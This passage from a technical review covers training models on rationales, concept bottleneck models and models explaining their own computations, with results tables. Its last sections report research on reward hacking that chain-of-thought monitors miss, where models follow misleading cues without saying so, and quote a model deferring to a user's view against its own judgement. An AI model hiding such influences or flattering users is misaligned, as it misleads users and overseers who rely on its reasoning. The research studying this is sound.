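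Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact*, used the same method for questions about photographs, but took the rationales from computer programs. A language model writes a program to answer the question, for instance by finding and counting objects. If the program gets the right answer, software removes unused branches and repetition from the record of its steps, and the result becomes the rationale. The rationale accurately describes how the program reached its answer, but the model trained to imitate it may reach the same answer another way.

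### Fifty tokens before the answer

The small model trained by Hsieh and colleagues can skip the rationale at inference because it never uses a rationale as input when predicting a label. Given the label prefix, it outputs only the label. Whatever it gained from training on rationales is already in its parameters.

Suppose the input is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the answer is one token and the rationale is 50. A language model can process the whole input and produce the first output token in one pass. Each further token needs another pass, because it depends on the one before. Leaving out the rationale therefore saves 50 of the 51 passes.

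| | Answer only | Rationale, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model | 1 | 51 |
| Tokens processed | 100 | 150 |
| Operations, 220 million parameters | 44 billion | 66 billion |

The last row assumes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The rationale increases the arithmetic by only half, but the model has to run its passes one after another, so the wait could be up to 51 times as long. With an input of 10 tokens, the arithmetic would be six times as much. A model can also avoid the extra arithmetic and delay by stopping after its answer, but only if it answers before it explains.

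*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports times for models that explain before they answer. A model with 7 billion parameters took about 0.12 seconds per question without rationales and 40 seconds with them, and one with 13 billion took 3.5 and 60 seconds. The ratios, about 330 and 17, are too far apart to give a general figure. The delay is large even allowing for the study's method, which had the models write ten rationales per question and vote on the answer. Training with rationales took only 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as training without them.

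In the example above, the two versions of each input total 251 tokens, about 2.5 times the 101 for the label alone, though Hsieh and colleagues call the extra training computation slight. Writing the rationales takes far more computation. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, so by the same count, PaLM would do about 490 times as much arithmetic to write one rationale as the small model does to train on that example once.

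Skipping the rationale also leaves the user without an explanation. To get one, the user has to run the small model again with the other prefix. The second run doesn't take the first run's label as input, so the rationale could support a different answer.

### Shuffled rationales

If rationales improve accuracy by teaching a small model to reason, scrambling them should remove the benefit. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this with three small language models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. (A CoT, or chain of thought, is a rationale that sets out reasoning step by step.) A model with 7 billion parameters was given the correct answers and wrote the rationales. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three small models.

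| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Label, then a few key words | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |

Rationales helped most when they came after the label, and shuffling their words then made little difference. Shuffling greatly reduced accuracy when the rationales came before the label, leaving it at 32.9 per cent on QuaRel. Each QuaRel question has two options, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the models must often have failed to give a valid answer.

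Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few words from each rationale worked as well as the whole text when chosen with a gradient method, which estimates how much each word contributes to the label. Words that people picked out as important also helped, but less, with an average of 73.4 on QuaRel. Words chosen with Word2Vec, an older method that compares words by meaning, gave almost no benefit. The choice of words therefore mattered, even though the words didn't need to form a sentence. In the attention experiments of Herrewijnen and colleagues, by contrast, random words often did as well as human highlights.

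These gains are poor evidence that the small models learned to reason, since a jumble of words contains no argument. The words more likely helped them connect the question with the right answer. So a model that becomes more accurate after training on rationales may still write explanations that have little to do with how it answers.

Putting the label first doesn't always help, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments it lowered accuracy. The two studies used different models, tasks and rationales, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

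### Lower accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks

Zhu and colleagues ran the broadest test in language models. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 18 datasets, once with answers alone and once with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. This was explain-then-predict training, so the results don't apply directly to models that learn labels and rationales as separate tasks.

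Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, but rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of arithmetic problems. It also rose on two sets of science questions. Of the losses that the researchers examined further, the largest was on judging whether two questions from the website Quora had the same meaning. Accuracy on that task fell by 9.2 points, or by 4.7 when the researchers searched for better training settings. Rationales generally helped more on tasks where training on answers alone gave poor results. The pattern was similar with other models and other sources of rationales.

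To test whether the rationales lowered accuracy merely by separating the question from the answer, the researchers replaced them with meaningless markers of the same length on three tasks. Accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training, so the content of the rationales had caused the drop.

They then looked at 100 questions that the model got wrong with rationales and right without. The rationale was unsound in 57, missed the point in 18, and did little more than repeat the question in 23. For a news story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference for its users, the model wrote about the company's decisions and chose "business", when the right category was science and technology. Only 2 of the 100 answers contradicted their rationales, so a bad rationale can easily lead to a wrong answer when the model writes it first.

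Training with rationales did improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 51 points after training on answers alone and 6 points after training with rationales. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Writing a different rationale each time gives a model's answers more opportunity to vary, which may account for part of the improvement.

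### Compared with people's explanations

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations written by people and by four language models for the same 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims that medical experts had checked against evidence. Four BERT-style classifiers received an explanation with every example, in both training and testing. The study therefore measures how useful explanations are as input, but doesn't show whether a model would learn more from writing them.

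Classifiers did better with either kind of explanation than with none. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised average accuracy by 29 points, and the best set of model-written explanations, from GPT-4o mini, raised it by 19. On the health claims, the language models' explanations were more useful than the experts'. The e-SNLI comparison favours people, however, because their explanations nearly always reveal the label, while the researchers had told the language models not to hint at it. This leakage probably accounts for some of the 10-point gap, and a classifier in real use would have no such hints.

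Fine-tuning can also make a model's explanations more like people's. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) used a program to convert explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Before fine-tuning, the language model's explanations formed a tight cluster far from the human ones. Afterwards, the average human and model explanations for each scenario had a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. Individual explanations can still differ when the averages match, and resemblance to human explanations is evidence only that the model's explanations are plausible.

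### Rewarding the right answer

Reasoning models write a long text before each answer, and they can learn to do so without rationales to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which started as an ordinary pretrained language model. It wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and separately rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but it didn't assess the reasoning itself.

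The program then subtracted the group's average from each of the 16 rewards and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1, and the rest have 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

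R1-Zero had no rationales to imitate, but its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its own steps. Imitating rationales can also bring large gains on tasks where intermediate steps matter. Zhu and colleagues found a rise of more than 40 points in arithmetic. R1-Zero's training took a lot of compute. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, each limited to 32,768 tokens at first and to twice that later.

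R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the developers began training the full model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance.

A later stage used about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Some were the model's own best solutions, which the developers selected much as STaR does, and others didn't involve reasoning. The developers still needed labels, because a program can check a number or run code but can't check whether an essay is helpful. For tasks that a program can't check, they trained separate models to supply the reward, using 66,000 comparisons made by another of their language models and 106,000 responses marked safe or unsafe.

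R1-Zero had no human rationales to copy, so its training did not reward it for sounding like a person. The training also did not reward it for describing its own computation accurately. A solution with a faulty step received the same reward as a sound one if both ended in the right answer.

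## From 2023: concept labels supplied by models

Concept bottleneck models normally need a label for every concept in every training image, which came to about 3.7 million judgements for the bird photographs in CUB. From 2023, researchers began to get these labels from models already trained to match images with text. This made the labels cheap, but it was less certain that a score called "red head" measured whether a bird had a red head.

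### A bottleneck in four steps

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a bottleneck without any concept labels from people. People still supply the class labels, such as the species. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class: its important features, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program deletes long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name ("a cat" for the class "cat") and concepts that seem to be missing from the training images.
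2. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with written descriptions, scores every training image for every concept. An existing image network also processes each image.
3. The training program adds a layer to the image network with one unit per concept, and adjusts it until each unit's scores rise and fall across the images as CLIP's do. It drops any unit that still matches poorly.
4. It then trains a final layer to predict the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

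The third step measures the match between a unit and CLIP with

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot\bar p^{\,3}}{\|\bar q^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar p^{\,3}\|}$$

Here q lists the unit's scores for all the training images and p lists CLIP's scores for the concept. The bars mean that both lists are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the program then cubes each entry. An image that is 3 standard deviations above average on both lists adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the top of the fraction, while an image that is 1 standard deviation above average on both adds 1. Matching therefore depends mostly on the images that show the concept most strongly.

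The table compares the bottleneck's accuracy with that of ordinary networks. The fourth column is for an ordinary network with the same limit on the weights in its final layer.

| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, limited weights | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
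| CUB (birds) | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, partly because the weights were limited. Without the limit, accuracy on Places365 rose to 48.3 per cent, but the decisions became almost impossible to interpret because the ten strongest concepts accounted for very little of each decision.

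Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor. Most of that time was spent running CLIP and the image network over the training images, a step needed only once per dataset. The rest took under four hours even for ImageNet, which has over a million images.

In one test, the ImageNet model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet because it gave a high score to "a hat". Setting that score to zero corrected the answer. But the concept layer can't show why the model detected a hat.

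### Whether a score matches its name

The main objection to this method is that each unit learns to copy CLIP's scores, not a person's judgement. If CLIP gives a high score for "a red head" to anything that resembles a woodpecker, the unit will too, and this may even improve the model's accuracy in classifying woodpeckers.

Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten highest-scoring images for each of the 4,505 ImageNet units and asked whether the concept's name fitted them. Workers agreed that it did in 76.4 per cent of ratings, compared with 65.2 per cent for automatically named units in an ordinary network. But the top ten images can't show how often a unit misses the concept in other images, or responds when the concept is absent.

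Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine-made labels with existing reference labels across whole training sets. The first figure in the table is precision, the percentage of concepts marked as present by the model that were actually present. The second is recall, the percentage of concepts actually present that the model marked as present.

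| Labelling model | Computer-drawn shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA, which answers questions about images | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The models did worst on simple shapes and colours, which any person could label. The researchers suspect that the drawings differed too much from the photographs the models were trained on. They did not test larger models, which might label better but would cost more to run.

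Poor concepts often had little effect on the main task. In predicting a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, a bottleneck trained on human labels had an F1 score of 0.95, and the label-free bottleneck had 0.99. Yet the average AUC for the concepts was 0.75 with human labels and 0.41 without. In 2026 the same team reported 0.93 and 0.68 for the same comparison. Human labels were well ahead both times, but the earlier AUCs are hard to interpret because they differ so much from the later ones and 0.41 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

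The detector's high figures on birds may also be misleading. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, examined VLG-CBM, a bottleneck that uses this detector. VLG-CBM normally assigns concepts to classes first, then looks for each concept only in images of those classes. A label that can appear only on pictures of grebes is almost another name for "grebe". When the researchers replaced the concepts with random words, the model was still nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, using only one or two of the words per decision. Accuracy fell sharply when the detector had to check every image for every concept.

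### The right part of the picture

A concept score can be correct for the wrong reason, as when a model infers the colour of a wing from the head. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether each concept's score relied on the right part of the image. In test images where the concept was visible, they made a Grad-CAM heatmap for its score and drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the peak. The region score is the percentage of boxes that touched the region annotators had marked.

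The table compares the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues with a sequential bottleneck trained on human labels. Both used the same image network. Concept precision is the average precision for predicting the concepts.

| Dataset | Region score: label-free | Region score: human labels | Concept precision: label-free | Concept precision: human labels | Task accuracy: label-free | Task accuracy: human labels |
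|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 55.5 | 52.0 | 10.7 | 57.9 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 57.6 | 55.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 63.8 | 64.5 | 21.3 | 56.9 | 72.6 | 81.4 |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 66.5 | 88.2 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 19.8 | 64.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 34.3 | 56.2 | 18.2 | 28.2 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 91.3 | 85.9 | 40.0 | 69.9 | 33.6 | 35.5 |

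Human labels gave much better region scores on both bird datasets, but the label-free model scored slightly higher on objects and clearly higher on faces. Those higher scores don't make its concepts as good, because the region score covers only images where the concept is present, and the label-free model was much worse at detecting whether a concept was present. The test is also lenient, because the box covers about a sixth of the picture.

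Human labels for a whole image don't show where the concept is either. Yan and colleagues therefore built EA-CBM, which also trains on marked regions. It scores each concept in every square of a 16 by 16 grid and averages the 256 scores to get the concept score. One extra loss matches the features inside a marked region to the right concept, and another discourages high scores outside it. A third compares the effect of blurring the marked region with that of blurring another part of the same object, since only blurring the marked region should lower the concept score much.

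EA-CBM's region scores ranged from 83.2 to 99.9. Removing all three losses lowered them by 35 to 81 points but barely changed task accuracy or concept precision.

The method still had higher region scores than every competing model on all six datasets when only 5 per cent of the training images, or roughly 300 photographs for CUB, had concept labels and marked regions. Its task accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's.

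### Asking about the most uncertain concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combined a small number of human labels with CLIP. They used CLIP's embedding of each image, which is a list of numbers, rather than its score for a concept's name. Images that look alike tend to have similar embeddings, so a label on one image is evidence about others like it.

A statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads the labels. It measures the similarity of two images a and b as

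$$K(a,b)=\alpha^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z_a-z_b\|^2}{2\rho^2}\Big)$$

where z is an image's embedding, and α and ρ are fitted to the data. If both are 1, an annotated image at a squared distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.78, and one at a squared distance of 8 has 0.02. The nearer image has far more influence on the prediction. If no annotated image is close, the method reports high uncertainty, which shows where a human label would help most.

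The researchers started with 40 images on which every concept was labelled, then added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. In each round, their method selected the concepts it was least certain about for labelling. The table gives F1 scores for the main task and for the concepts.

| Measure | Human labels on all images | Human labels on 340 images | Label-free | 340 images with CLIP embeddings |
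|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes: task | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Shapes: concepts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Faces: task | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Faces: concepts | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Skin lesions: task | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Skin lesions: concepts | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Birds: task | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Birds: concepts | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

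The label-free bottleneck nearly matched full human labelling on the bird task, scoring 0.67 against 0.69, but its concept score was only 0.48, against 0.86 with full human labelling. Human labels on 340 images closed most of that gap. For birds, labelling all 112 concepts on 340 photographs would take 38,080 judgements, compared with about 538,000 for the whole training set.

Some of the gain comes from the image model rather than the way the labels were spread. The bottlenecks in the first two columns used a different network, which may explain why the new method beat even full labelling on the bird task. When the researchers replaced CLIP with another image model, DINO, a linear layer trained on 340 labelled images predicted the concepts for faces and skin lesions at least as well. Choosing concepts by uncertainty improved the results further, but the method beat its competitors even with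 concepts chosen at random.

A language model can replace the human annotator. In Yu and Zhao (2026), *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, a large model lists yes-or-no concepts for a text task and the links between them. For restaurant reviews, judgements of the food and the service lead to an overall impression, which leads to the label. A small model learns to predict each concept, and a program selects the next texts for the large model to label, giving more weight to uncertainty about concepts with many links. The program also drops concepts whose labels look random because they are split too evenly between yes and no. This filter could remove a useful concept that applies to half of the texts.

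### A tenth of the bird labels

Cutting the number of concept labels can also have the opposite effect, where task accuracy collapses but concept accuracy holds. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026) trained three kinds of model on CUB with 100, 20 and 10 per cent of the concept labels.

| Model | Concept accuracy: all labels | 20% | 10% | Task accuracy: all labels | 20% | 10% |
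|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 90.8 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 65.3 | 24.1 | 10.4 |
| Concept embeddings | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 68.8 | 60.7 | 59.4 |
| Bottleneck with grouped filters | 90.6 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 63.5 |

The last model is the researchers' own. Its filters are units that each respond to one kind of visual pattern. Without extra annotation, the training program sorts them into 16 groups and adds a loss that rewards similar responses within a group and different responses between groups.

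The ordinary bottleneck's concept accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only about 20 per cent of the bird concepts are present in a typical image. A model that always answered "absent" would be right about 80 per cent of the time, so the fall from 90.8 to 85.5 per cent removes about half of the advantage over that strategy.

Having few labels doesn't always ruin performance on the main task. In *Concepts Worth Having*, an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.63 on the main task with labels on 7 per cent of the bird images, compared with 0.69 with labels on all of them. The two studies trained their models differently, and Huang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

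It is also unclear how the grouped filters helped. With 20 per cent of the labels, the model that used them predicted the concepts slightly less accurately than the ordinary bottleneck but identified more than twice as many birds correctly. Either better-organised evidence or concept leakage could explain this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that when labels are scarce, their measures of good organisation may reflect shortcuts.

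### Finding concepts first and naming them later

A language model's list can contain concepts that no image network could learn. De Santis and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin lesions. They avoided this by starting from patterns that a trained network already detected.

To find the patterns, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the network's internal features from a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Training minimises

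$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|a_i-\hat a_i\|^2+\lambda\|h_i\|_1\Big)$$

where a is the network's features for an image, â is the rebuilt version and h is the list. The second term adds up the entries of h, so training keeps most of them at zero. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognisable pattern.

GPT-4.1 names each pattern after comparing ten images that trigger it with ten that don't. It then labels about 1,000 images for each name, and the researchers train a new concept layer on those labels. They don't use the pattern's own scores as concepts because the name is only a guess about what the pattern means.

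Naming and labelling cost $0.16 per concept, or about $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. The bird concepts needed roughly 278,000 labels. A person making one label per second would take 77 hours and cost $770 at $10 an hour.

To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues counted the concepts needed to account for 95 per cent of a decision. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three account for 90 per cent and the fourth brings the total to 96 per cent, so the count is four. The table gives accuracy when the average count is five.

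| Dataset | Ordinary network | Label-free bottleneck | Bottleneck from discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.7 | 58.1 | 73.7 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 |

The label-free bottleneck had reached 74.3 per cent accuracy on birds in its original tests, so much of its accuracy depended on using more concepts per decision. The new method can also rely on information that isn't in its concepts. In a test on birds, its real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when decisions used three to five concepts, but about the same accuracy with ten or more. The concept layer agreed well with GPT-4.1's labels, with an AUC of 0.90 on birds, but nobody checked those labels against human ones.

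Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, used no concept labels at all. They also start with a sparse autoencoder, but keep only the patterns needed to imitate an ordinary classifier, called the teacher. People still supply the class labels. In each round, the program finds the error R that remains when it predicts the teacher's outputs from the patterns chosen so far. It then adds the pattern with the highest score:

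$$s_j=\frac{\|c_j^{\top}R\|}{\|c_j\|+\epsilon}$$

Here c_j lists how strongly pattern j responds to each image, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the errors on three images are 2, −1 and −1. A pattern that responds only to the first image scores 2, while one that responds equally to all three scores 0 because it can't help tell the images apart.

Across six image datasets, the method kept an average of 145 concepts and came within 0.4 points of the teacher's accuracy. It can also stop early when its confidence score is high. It needed two concepts to recognise one photograph of a gorilla but 14 for a difficult photograph of a polar bear. Classifying skin lesions took far more concepts than the other tasks, and the method needed 135 to reach just 90 per cent of its own full accuracy.

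Finally, an automated agent names the concepts. It can edit images to test, for example, whether a pattern responds to colour or shape. The names don't affect the model's accuracy, so a wrong name would not show up in the results. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. The person should also look for misleading clues, because the method chooses concepts that reproduce the teacher's decisions, including any that the teacher made for a bad reason.

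## From 2025: explanation labels measured from the model itself

The agent that names concepts in *AnyBottle* edits images to find out what a pattern responds to. In 2025, researchers began using the results of such experiments as explanation labels, so the target is what the model did, not what a person would say about it. Suppose a language model answers B to a multiple-choice question that comes with the hint "The answer is B". A program removes the hint and asks again. The label records that the original answer depended on the hint if the model now answers C, and that it didn't if the model still answers B.

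These labels avoid the problem Jacovi and Goldberg raised, that people can't supply the correct explanation of a model's decision. The program makes each label by comparing two answers, so nobody has to write one. But each label is true of only one model, so the program has to repeat the experiment for every new model, and ideally again after training changes a model.

### Three kinds of experiment

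Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to answer three kinds of question about another, fixed model, which they call the target:

- **How would the answer change without the hint?** A program runs the target on a question with and without a hint, as in the example above.
- **How would the answer change if part of the computation were different?** The target completes "Paris is the capital of". The program also runs it on "Rome is the capital of", then copies the internal numbers for one word from the second run into a block of layers in the first. The answer might change from France to Italy or stay the same.
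- **What does this internal pattern respond to?** The patterns come from a sparse autoencoder, and a typical label is "city names".

The model that learns to answer is called the explainer. To ask it about a pattern, the program inserts the pattern's numbers into the explainer's input in place of a word. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p\big(T(M,q)\mid q\big)\big]$$

where q is the question, M is the target and p is the probability that the explainer gives to a text. T(M, q) is the result of the experiment on M, and it takes the place of the sentence that a person would have written. The loss has no term for a main task, because the explainer only explains.

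The table gives the percentage of explanations that correctly stated both whether the target's answer would change and what it would be.

| Experiment | Target | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model | Copy before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint removed | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hint removed | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |
| Numbers replaced | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
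| Numbers replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |

The hint experiment needed 12,642 training examples per target. The full set of pattern descriptions contained about 131,000 per layer, or 4 million in all, but the explainer reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores with only 1,024 per layer, or roughly 32,000 in all.

Labels for the first two kinds of question record what happened. The labels that describe patterns are less direct, because a language model wrote them after looking at texts that activated each pattern. Li and colleagues checked 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had received the lowest possible score. About 44 had been compared with a poor label, and only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer.

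### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

Li and colleagues' main hypothesis, which they call privileged access, is that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The table above supports this, but close relatives of a model can explain it as well as the model itself can. On descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's patterns, a copy of the model scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-following version scored 57.1 and the copy scored 43.5.

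The advantage may therefore come from having similar internal numbers. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose lists of numbers are a different length, needed an extra layer to convert the target's numbers into its own format. It scored 63.9 when that layer started from random values and 74.1 when the researchers had first trained it to match the two formats, so some of the original gap came from poor conversion. Li and colleagues report that an explainer generally does better the more closely its internal numbers resemble the target's.

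It is also unclear how much the explainer uses the copied numbers. In the replacement experiment, Qwen3-8B's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 when the researchers trained it without them, and it still beat Llama, which had them. Much of what the explainer needs must be in the text of the question.

A simpler explanation for the hint results is that a copy can work out what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while a different model has to learn which mistakes the target makes. That advantage would show only that the copy behaves like the target, not that it can observe its own computation. Training also changes the copy, so it is explaining the model as it was before training.

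### Detecting an influence without stating it

A model that can answer a direct question about a hint may still leave the hint out of its explanations. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on each skill separately. As hints, they inserted a random word or a biased opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions from e-SNLI and from a set about social situations.

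For the first skill, the models learned from examples to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. On new questions, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. But when these models explained an answer in their own words, they struggled to mention the influences they could detect, and often wrote only that the word had not affected the decision.

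For the second skill, the researchers used the same reinforcement learning method as the developers of R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 explanations for each answer, and each explanation received the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } M=I\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward therefore penalises a model for mentioning a harmless insertion as well as for omitting an influential one. Half of the examples had influential insertions, so always mentioning the insertion would earn an average of only 0.5, and so would never mentioning it.

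The table gives Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. The last two columns are for datasets that the models had not trained on.

| Model and insertion | Familiar data, before | Familiar data, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
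| Qwen, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The training worked well on familiar data, but only the models trained on opinions clearly improved on new datasets. Opinions come from a short list of set phrases, so they are probably easier to recognise.

Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Training Llama on opinions raised its score for random words from 0.048 to 0.178. Cheah and colleagues describe this result in reverse, as transfer from random words to opinions, and suggest that the model had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. But in their results table, training on random words raised the score for opinions only from 0.038 to 0.057. Qwen showed no clear transfer on familiar data in either direction.

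Even the high scores would be lower in ordinary use, because Phi-CCT falls when influential insertions are rare. A model that scores 0.66 on this balanced data could score about 0.33 if only 4 per cent of the insertions were influential.

Cheah and colleagues also measured influence only once, before training. If the model's answers changed during training, some labels would have become wrong, and some of the improvement could come from answers that shifted to fit the labels. The researchers did not measure how far the answers shifted or whether accuracy fell. They did check for two shortcuts, and found that the models didn't copy more of the question but did write shorter explanations, especially when those explanations mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant, but it is also less useful to a reader.

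### Acknowledging a hint in the reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a person or another model can check the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. This works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mention such influences, using a method called verbalization fine-tuning (VFT).

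They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, and found cases where the cue changed Llama's answer but its reasoning didn't mention the cue. For these cases, a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, edited the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the wrong answer. They then trained Llama on these edited texts and on examples where the cue had made no difference, so the cue's measured effect on Llama determined when the training texts acknowledged it.

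The researchers next used reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward that favoured the wrong answers suggested by the cues. Every version of the model learned to follow the cues almost all of the time, but the versions differed in whether their reasoning revealed it. The table gives results for cues that were not part of VFT.

| Preparation | Cue acknowledged, before the faulty reward | Cue acknowledged, afterwards | Undetected wrong answers, afterwards |
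|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Before training with the faulty reward, teaching the model to ignore cues gave the lowest share of undetected wrong answers, 2.5 per cent compared with 6 per cent for VFT. That advantage disappeared once the reward favoured following the cues. VFT doesn't conflict with such a reward, because a model can follow a cue and acknowledge it. VFT lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73 to 70 per cent. After training with the faulty reward, accuracy was about 63 per cent with VFT and 65 per cent without it.

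Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a second model, the simulator, to judge a model's reasoning. The simulator reads a question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how that model would answer a changed version of the question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful version more probable and the original reasoning less so. *STaR* also trained a model on its own selected reasoning, but selected reasoning that led to the right answer.

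In one example, a user describes eating a doughnut that her husband was saving, asks whether this was wrong, and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning did not mention her opinion. After training, it still deferred to her, but its reasoning now showed why. It wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

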